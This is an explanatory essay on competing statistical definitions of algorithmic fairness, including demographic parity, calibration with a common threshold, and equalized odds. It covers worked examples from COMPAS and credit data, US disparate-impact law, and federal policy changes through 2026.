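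Demographic parity does not specify the common admission rate, and the choice of rate affects who is harmed. With a real gap of 20 points, the college could also equalise by admitting 40% of each group. Accuracy would again be at most 90%, but now the mistakes would be that 200 capable members of group A lose their places, and nobody in group B would gain. Reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down.

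Yeom and Tschantz leave the value of $\alpha$ to social research and public dialogue. Even a value that is right for a group can be wrong for the people within it. In the earlier case where the real gap is zero, half of group B might be parents, with 300 of the 500 parents and 300 of the 500 non-parents capable of completing the course. All 300 capable non-parents pass the test, which is held in the evening, but only 100 of the capable parents do.

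To reach demographic parity, the college lowers the pass mark for group B until 600 applicants qualify. If the non-parents who failed scored just below the old mark and the parents scored well below it, all 200 extra places go to non-parents who are not ready for the course, and the 200 capable parents are still rejected. This can happen even though the groups are equal in ability, their admission rates match, and Theorem 4.3 applies.

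## The view that decisions should follow measured differences

Equal admission rates failed the capable parents in that example because the rule fixed how many members of a group got places, but not which ones. Some statisticians, economists and philosophers therefore think a decision-maker should estimate the relevant quality for each person as accurately as the information allows, then hold everyone to the same standard. In their view, decisions are not unfair just because more members of one group are rejected, detained or wrongly flagged. This view relies on WYSIWYG, since it depends on the measurements being broadly sound.

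### Similar people and comparable scores

The moral basis for this view is Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. A defendant has a serious complaint if a court detains them and releases someone who is the same in every way that matters, even if rates are equal across groups.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) usually favour treating people who pose similar risks alike. By this standard, two defendants are similar if they have the same estimated probability of reoffending.

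For decisions to follow measured differences, a score has to indicate the same probability for everyone, so criminologists usually check calibration when they build or audit a risk tool. Raghavan gives the example of a score of 15% that corresponds to an actual risk of 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black defendants. A court that detained everyone scoring 15% or more would then detain Black defendants at a lower actual risk than white defendants. A judge who knew this would also have a reason to take race into account when reading the score. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) links equal predictive accuracy to what a decision-maker ought to believe about the person being scored.

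Risk tools can also reduce detention. In a Virginia experiment, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at these agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released as those at other agencies, and the people released were less risky on average.

### The argument for one threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, put the case for a common threshold in mathematical form. Let $p$ be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let $d$ be 1 if the court detains them and 0 if it does not. The cost of detaining one person, $c$, is expressed as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one violent crime. The value of a detention policy is then

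$$u = E[\,d \times (p - c)\,]$$

where $E$ is the average over all defendants. Each detention contributes $p - c$, which is positive only if the risk exceeds the cost. The best policy therefore detains everyone above $c$ and nobody below it, whatever their race. If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the cost of a detention, the threshold is 25%. Suppose a court instead detained someone with a 20% risk and released someone with a 40% risk. Swapping them would prevent 0.2 more crimes on average without detaining anyone extra.

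A court that must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race. It would then release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants who pose the same risk. In the United States, such a policy would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a common threshold can also be best for each community separately. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so a community bears much of the harm when a court releases its high-risk members. Likewise, borrowers who default pay fees and damage their own credit. This argument assumes that each kind of mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects.

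The best estimate of risk may need to take group membership into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that applied one cut-off to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore favour including sex in the estimate, as Wisconsin does. By contrast, adding race to the 2017 study's own risk model did not improve its predictions in these data.

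### Infra-marginality

Using the same threshold for every group usually produces unequal error rates, even when every score is correct. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, everyone's risk is either 20% or 60%, and a court flags anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 300 | 120 |
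| Flagged, without the outcome | 200 | 80 |
| All people without the outcome | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The scores are calibrated, the rule is the same for everyone, and 60% of flagged people in each group have the outcome. But group A's false positive rate is three times group B's. Group B has the higher false negative rate, at 57% compared with 25% for group A. ProPublica found the same pattern in COMPAS.

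Comparing marginal people, those right at the decision threshold, shows whether two groups face the same standard. A group's error rates depend on its threshold, but also on how many of its members are far from that threshold, and on which side. A high false positive rate may therefore mean that a group faces a harsher threshold, or only that more of its members are at high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

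The court in the example could equalise the false positive rates in two ways. It could flag 200 of group B's low-risk members, although equally low-risk members of group A would go unflagged. This would be levelling down, since nobody in group A would gain. Alternatively, it could stop flagging about 333 of group A's high-risk members, of whom 200 would later have the outcome.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a falling false positive rate does not always mean a group is better off. They imagine prosecutors starting to charge people, mostly Black, with minor drug offences, and courts releasing these low-risk defendants before trial. If this added 500 people at 20% risk to group A, its false positive rate would fall from 33% to 20%. None of the original defendants would be treated better, and 500 more people would face charges.

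Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates would encourage developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested a different way of meeting the requirement. They made a risk score for Broward County less informative about Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the score ranked a Black reoffender above a Black non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76% and barely better than chance. The Black defendants it still flagged were no longer the riskiest. A developer can therefore equalise false positive rates by making predictions worse, although a rule that also equalised false negative rates would make this harder.

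### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downsides of requiring parity, using the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They built a new model that predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years without using race. They then compared detention rules that each held 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. The table compares three rules against one that applies a single threshold to everyone.

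| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would detain about 51 lower-risk people instead of 51 higher-risk people. Most of those newly detained would be white and most of those released would be Black, because the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Parity would thus harm lower-risk white defendants and lead to more victims of crime, while the single threshold disproportionately harms Black defendants who would not have reoffended.

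The percentages are relative to the violent crime expected under the single threshold, so they do not mean that 9% more defendants would reoffend. The calculation uses arrests to measure crime and assumes that courts follow the score exactly. The error that Barenstein found in ProPublica's two-year samples may also affect the percentages. The comparison holds the number of detainees fixed, but a court could reduce wrongful detention in every group by raising the threshold for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest this, as well as supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

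In the 2018 paper's example, if 25% were the best threshold for everyone, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but that must be a slip, since it then says that white defendants would face the stricter rule.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

Infra-marginality explains why error rates can differ under a fair rule, but a critic might reply that the rule is not really fair in such cases. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) tried to find a case where nobody could doubt the fairness. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly given a weighted coin, labeled with its probability of landing heads, and then randomly sent to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports that probability as the person's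 score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
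| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct among heads predictions | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence, so it cannot be unfair to anyone because of their room. Even though the base rates are equal, it still violates equalized odds and demographic parity because the coins in room B are closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict.

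The algorithm also violates predictive parity, the definition Northpointe relied on. Hedden considers 11 statistical criteria, and the example rules out all but calibration as requirements for fairness. It does not prove that fairness requires calibration, but Hedden argues for that separately, on the ground that a score should carry the same evidential weight in every group. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

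Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for example if an algorithm secretly uses race. He also focuses more on predictions than on decisions, and suggests that institutions might sometimes apply different thresholds to different groups to counter injustice elsewhere. His argument therefore supports calibrated scores more strongly than a common threshold.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the coin example differs from real predictions about people. One can learn a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant many times, so it has to rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's records may infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that such predictions may need further safeguards, such as equalized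 odds, even if predictions about coins do not.

Hedden offers a second version of the coin example, in which the algorithm predicts behaviour such as loan default from ordinary features and people are again assigned to rooms at random. But he stipulates that each score is the person's true probability, which a real model cannot guarantee. The reply therefore limits what the coin example proves. It is less clear that equalized odds would meet the complaint, because equalizing two groups' error rates still leaves a defendant judged by other people's records.

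Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions the case for calibration. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some but not others. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge therefore cannot infer from calibration by race how likely a Black woman with a score of seven is to reoffend. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding sex to the model would help here, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can always be defined as a group. Someone must therefore decide which groups matter, and calibration provides no basis for that choice.

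Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, objects to a weaker form of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. A score that reported 10% risks as 90% and 90% risks as 10% could pass this test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Eva would require each group's average score to reflect its base rate. Full calibration already ensures this, as in the earlier example, where group A's average score and base rate are both 40%. The criticism matters more for COMPAS, whose ranks from 1 to 10 are not probabilities. *Reevaluating COMPAS* considers Eva's criterion for that tool.

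### Discrimination with calibrated scores

Even a fully calibrated score can be used to discriminate if its designer leaves out information about individuals. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods to exclude minorities.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 15%. In a mostly Black neighbourhood, 600 applicants have a 5% risk and 400 have a 35% risk, so the average is 17%. If the bank scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, all 1,000 applicants get a score of 17% and are refused. The score is calibrated, provided that Black and white residents of the neighbourhood default equally often, but the bank has turned away 600 people whose risk is below its 15% limit.

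Ignoring information can also favour a group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is 30% or more. In their example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The court uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average of 20%. These scores are calibrated too, yet the court detains only Black defendants.

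Defenders of a common threshold can reply that both institutions broke the other half of the rule, which is to use the best available estimate. That answers the objection in principle, but outsiders may struggle to tell when an institution has broken the rule, because scores and outcomes alone do not show whether a developer lacked information or chose to ignore it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored information, but their own standard statistical model predicted violent re-arrest slightly better than COMPAS did. They conclude that auditors need to inspect the algorithm as well as its results.

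### Who decides what counts as similar

Friedler and colleagues observe that choosing how to represent people and measure the distance between them entirely determines what fairness means. Even if similarity is defined as equal risk, someone must still decide which outcome to predict and which facts to use. Two well-calibrated models that use different facts can give different risk estimates for the same person.

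Defendants with equal risk may also differ in other ways that matter. A court might think it worse to detain a single parent than someone without children. Suppose a violent crime is four times as bad as detaining most defendants, but only twice as bad as detaining a single parent. By the formula above, the threshold would be 25% for most defendants and 50% for single parents. A single parent with a 40% risk would go free, while a childless defendant with the same risk would be detained.

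Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such exceptions. They also recognise that a university may want a diverse student body, and that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. They propose that statisticians estimate risk as accurately as possible, while policymakers openly debate how to weigh mistakes and where to set thresholds. This separation makes the value judgements easier to see. The case for a common threshold then depends on the claim that mistakes harm everyone equally.

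### Calibration to a biased record

A calibrated score matches the records, including any bias in them. If uneven policing inflates one group's arrests, a score calibrated to those arrests will overstate the group's risk, and a common threshold will in practice be stricter for its members. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased records perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They recommend predicting outcomes that they consider less prone to such bias, such as arrests for violent crime or failure to repay a loan. Equalized odds would not solve the problem, because it relies on the same records.

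Bias in the information used to make a prediction is easier to correct if the outcome is recorded accurately. If police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a past drug arrest is less predictive of a Black defendant's future conduct. A model that includes race can learn to give such arrests less weight, but one that omits race will tend to overestimate the risk of Black defendants who have them.

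## The view that groups should receive similar decisions

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It does not use recorded outcomes, so bias in those outcomes cannot distort it as it can distort calibration and equalized odds. Arguments for it follow the two readings of "we're all equal" (WAE). Some supporters argue that gaps in the data mostly reflect bad measurement, while others argue that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. US employment law has applied a looser version of parity since the 1970s, but the federal government has been trying to abandon it since April 2025.

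### The argument from biased records

A biased measure can badly distort decisions. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted costs as a measure of need, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

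An institution's decisions can also prevent it from discovering its mistakes. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it wrongly refuses most applicants from one group, its records will contain little evidence of the error. Lending to both groups at the same rate would provide that evidence, though the bank would make more bad loans if its original estimate of the group's risk was right.

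In the healthcare case, however, the remedy was a better measure, which did not require anyone to decide in advance what share of patients should be Black. The factual case for parity is strongest where no better measure exists and there is independent reason to think the groups are alike. A gap in the records is not enough to make that case, because accurate records of a real difference would also show a gap.

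### Roemer's argument from circumstance

The moral argument applies even when the records are accurate. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer divides a population into types by circumstances such as their parents' education. He holds people responsible for their effort but not for their type.

Effort depends partly on circumstance. A child with no quiet place to work, for example, will probably study less. Roemer therefore compares each person with others of the same type. A student who studies 10 hours a week may study more than 80% of her type, while a student from a richer home needs 20 hours to reach the same rank. Roemer counts their efforts as equal. Opportunity is equal when people at the same rank in different types get the same outcome.

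If no policy can achieve this fully, Roemer would choose the policy $\phi$ that maximises

$$\int_0^1 \min_t v_t(\pi, \phi)\, d\pi$$

Here $v_t(\pi,\phi)$ is the outcome for a person of type $t$ at rank $\pi$, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The formula takes the worst-off type's outcome at each rank and averages these outcomes over the ranks. Harming a better-off type does not increase this value, so the formula gives no reason for levelling down.

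A college could apply the idea by admitting everyone who scores in the top 30% of their type on its test. Each type would have the same admission rate, as demographic parity requires. The method assumes that applicants' test ranks within their type match their ranks in effort.

How the college defines types affects who benefits. If it defines them by race alone, a surgeon's daughter competes with poorer children of her own race and will tend to outrank them. Equal admission rates across races might then do little for the poor. Adding income or schooling to the definition would help, though the college would need more information about each applicant.

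The argument is also more persuasive for institutions that develop ability than for jobs in which mistakes harm other people. A medical school can take unequal schooling into account and then teach its students what they missed, but a hospital hiring a surgeon has a duty to patients as well as applicants.

Davis, Williams and Yang go further in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They argue that standard fairness methods assume an idealised society and cannot correct inequalities built up over generations. For example, if banks denied a group mortgages for decades, lending to it at an equal rate now would not make up for the property its members never acquired. They want designers to build systems that undo such harm, with attention to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, and to scrap systems that cannot. This could justify selecting a group at a higher rate than others, though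 the argument leaves open how much higher and for how long.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratios

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a hiring gap as evidence of adverse impact if

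$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)} < 0.8$$

where $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the employer selects the applicant and $b$ is the group with the highest selection rate. The same arithmetic works outside employment. COMPAS rated 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants as low risk, a ratio of 0.63.

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Ratio to highest rate |
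|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 27 | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 0.67 |

The employer selects 23.5% of Black applicants and 28.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is also 0.82. The employer therefore passes the test for both race and sex, although it selects Black women at two-thirds of the rate for white men.

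New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, would reveal this gap. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate these ratios, which the city calls impact ratios, and must publish the results. The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

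The city sets no minimum ratio, so the employer above could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude the smallest subgroups. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit may lend authority to an unequal policy if it begins only after an institution has decided what its system should predict.

A ratio of selection rates can also make a large difference in rejections look small. If an employer accepts 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83, which passes the 0.8 threshold, even though the employer rejects the second group at two and a half times the rate of the first. When there are few applicants, chance can change the ratio substantially. Selecting five out of ten men and three out of ten women gives a ratio of 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The federal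 guidelines allow regulators to take sample size into account.

A low ratio does not by itself break the law. The legal doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

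A claim now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. This standard is weaker than demographic parity because it allows unequal rates when the job justifies them.

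### Detecting and removing disparate impact

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduces a test that needs only the data, so an auditor can use it even if an employer refuses to reveal how its algorithm works. The auditor tries to predict each applicant's sex, for example, from the other information in the file. If the prediction is little better than guessing, a rule using that information cannot select women and men at very different rates.

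The measure of success is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{P(\text{guess woman} \mid \text{man}) + P(\text{guess man} \mid \text{woman})}{2}$$

Random guessing gives 50%. Suppose a hiring rule selects 20% of women and 25% of men, exactly at the four-fifths limit. An auditor who guesses that everyone selected is a man, and everyone else a woman, will be wrong about 20% of the women and 75% of the men. The average is 47.5%. In general, if a rule selects a share $\beta$ of women and has disparate impact, someone can predict sex with an error of at most

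$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

If even the best possible predictor has an error above 47.5%, no rule that selects at least 20% of women from those data can have disparate impact. An auditor with a weak predictor might wrongly clear the data, so better machine learning makes the test more reliable. The test is strict because a data set fails if a predictor does even slightly better than chance. Information that matters for the job can also cause a failure if it differs between the groups.

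Feldman and colleagues also proposed a repair that replaces the scores at the same rank in each group with their median, which for two groups is the midpoint. In their invented example, women average 550 on the SAT and men 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their sex, so both receive 625. The order within each sex stays the same, and any cut-off now selects equal shares of women and men. The repair treats equal ranks as equal merit, as Roemer would if sex were the type.

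The loss of accuracy varied widely. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate, so 50% is no better than chance. On census records of 48,842 people, a full repair by sex reduced the accuracy of predicting high incomes from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, a repair by age, above and below 25, reduced accuracy from about 72% to 50%. A partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way to the midpoint, loses less accuracy but leaves some of the gap.

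The researchers also repaired the census data for race and sex together, to cover groups such as non-white women. The loss was about the same as the larger of the two losses from repairing for race or sex alone. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in each subgroup. Measuring these losses also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that reproduces them less accurately may be an improvement.

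### Which members of a group benefit

Dwork and colleagues objected that a firm hostile to a group could meet demographic parity by deliberately hiring the group's least qualified members, then use their poor results as an excuse to hire fewer people from the group later. Feldman and colleagues respond to a related tactic, in which a firm interviews two groups at equal rates but hires from them at unequal rates. Auditors can detect this by checking who gets the jobs, but that check doesn't detect a firm that deliberately hires weak candidates.

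Feldman and colleagues also suggest comparing smaller sets of people, such as the well-qualified members of each group. This would expose the firm, though they concede that the law may not protect such a subset. It also means giving up the idea that equal overall rates are enough. Dwork and colleagues propose combining parity between groups with similar treatment of similar people within each group. This would prevent a firm from passing over a group's strongest candidates, provided it can identify them. If its test underrates parents, as in the earlier college example, capable parents will still lose out.

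Parity can also harm a group that really differs from others. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B need tutoring, the groups are the same size, and there are places for 30% of all students. Equal rates would leave a quarter of the students in group A who need help without it, while some students in group B would get help they do not need. Roemer's theory does not require equal rates, because he wants equal outcomes for equal effort, which may mean giving more help to people in worse circumstances. The moral argument therefore supports parity best when the decision hands out something that everyone wants and can use, such as a training place, and does not support it for loans that borrowers cannot repay.

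### Whether equal rates require unequal treatment

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* notes that some people consider affirmative action the only way to make university admissions fair, while others consider it inherently unfair. Critics of parity in algorithmic decisions likewise consider it inherently unfair, because equal rates usually require a different threshold for each group.

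*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) involved this problem. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any repair has to deal with this circularity. Their own method would be unlawful for US hiring tests, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex.

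Institutions can narrow gaps without sorting individuals by race. Texas guaranteed places at the University of Texas to the top 10% of students at every high school, and the school a student attends correlates with race. An employer can replace a test with an equally good one that produces a smaller gap. But critics also object to some of these policies. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, treats even a race-neutral policy as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

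The opinion, dated 9 June 2026, calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to decide by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

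*Ricci* supports the claim that employers feel this pressure, but it also shows that the law already forbade New Haven's response. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the incentive remains nonetheless. The deeper disagreement is over whether an unintended gap can be wrong. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still objected to tests that worked as "built-in headwinds" against Black workers.

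The answer matters for algorithms because a model trained on biased records can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Under the narrower reading, a rejected applicant would have to show which practice caused the gap and propose an equally good alternative, often without being able to inspect the software.

### US policy since April 2025

The opinion followed President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements. It claims that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since Title VII gives employers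 a defence even after a worker has proved a disparity. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

Federal agencies have since withdrawn from this work. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025–2029 shifts attention from disparate impact to intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency considered them beyond its authority and thought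 they effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing too. The federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a plan to rescind its part of the guidelines for review. The National Law Review reported that the government planned to issue the final rule in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027.

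In October, the EEOC also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. In December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. The commission had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Without them, regulators will find it harder to notice a gap between groups.

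Title VII is still in force. The law firm Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can still sue employers themselves, and an employer who relied on the opinion could lose. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders therefore called the opinion a risk to employers.

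The Supreme Court may adopt the narrower reading. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a similar part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for employment. Title VII would be harder to narrow because Congress wrote the steps of a disparate-impact claim into the statute, but the Court could still strike down those steps if it found them unconstitutional.

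The opinion does not address age discrimination, which is the basis of a prominent case about hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants over 40 could jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged them.

Some states regulate automated hiring tools based on their effects. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, cover tools that have an adverse impact on a protected group, and count an employer's efforts to test for bias as relevant evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. The 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

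## The view that mistakes should fall equally on groups

Supporters of equal error rates believe that people who would not reoffend, default or cheat should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged whatever their group, and that an institution should miss the same share of those who would in each group. This standard, called equalized odds, takes account of what people go on to do, which demographic parity does not. ProPublica in effect applied it when it found COMPAS unfair.

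The case for equal error rates is clearest from the position of a defendant who would not commit a crime if released. A court may detain her because, on paper, she resembles people who reoffended, and it knows too little about her to tell the difference. If courts make this mistake twice as often with such people in her group as in another, the courts' ignorance harms her group more. Hardt and colleagues want to shift this "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the institution, which can reduce the uncertainty.

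Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds also allows approval rates to differ between groups that default at different rates. If one group defaults more often, a lender that could predict every default would refuse a larger share of that group and still satisfy equalized odds, because it would make no mistakes.

Some philosophers reach a similar position by appealing to equal care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King hold that an institution should care equally about each group it scores. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

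### Separate thresholds and coin flips

Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by adjusting the decisions of a finished model, without retraining it. For each group, they calculate the false positive rate and true positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotted on a graph, these pairs form an ROC curve. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for all groups, which means the groups must share a point on the graph. Where the curves cross, a different threshold for each group may be enough. At other points, the method has to randomize some decisions.

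Suppose a court uses a score with three levels, and each group has 100 people who would reoffend and 100 who would not.

| Score | Group A, would not reoffend | Group A, would reoffend | Group B, would not reoffend | Group B, would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Low | 70 | 30 | 84 | 45 |

If the court flags only people with high scores, its false positive rate is 10% for group A and 4% for group B, and it catches 40% of reoffenders in group A and 25% in group B. If it also flags medium scores in group B, that group's false positive rate rises to 16% and the share of its reoffenders caught rises to 55%, both higher than group A's. No pair of thresholds makes both rates equal across the groups, except flagging everyone or no one.

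The court can instead flag every high scorer in group B and toss a coin to decide whether to flag each medium scorer. On average, this flags six more people who would not reoffend and 15 more who would. Group B's rates become 10% and 40%, the same as group A's.

Among people who would not reoffend, the change is levelling down, because it makes six more people in group B worse off and nobody in group A better off. The court does catch more reoffenders. The burden falls only on group B's medium scorers, so if most of them were young, the young would bear most of it.

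*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises this use of chance. Everyone in a group who scores between the two thresholds faces the same odds, even if their scores differ. People in one group may also face odds that nobody in the other group can face. In the example, a medium scorer in group B has a 50% chance of being flagged, while a medium scorer in group A has no chance.

Equal opportunity is a weaker rule that protects only people with the better outcome. It does not require randomised decisions when the score is finely graded, because one fixed threshold per group is enough. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports that "active" methods, in which an institution gathers more information about some people before deciding, outperform randomisation.

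### The incentive to collect better data

Hardt and colleagues tested their rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of keeping up payments on all their accounts. The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold for each race.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
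| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid their loans were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have. Equalized odds removed that gap but made lending decisions much less accurate. The scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people, and the rule required the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose defaults were hardest to predict. It also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race than they were under equal opportunity.

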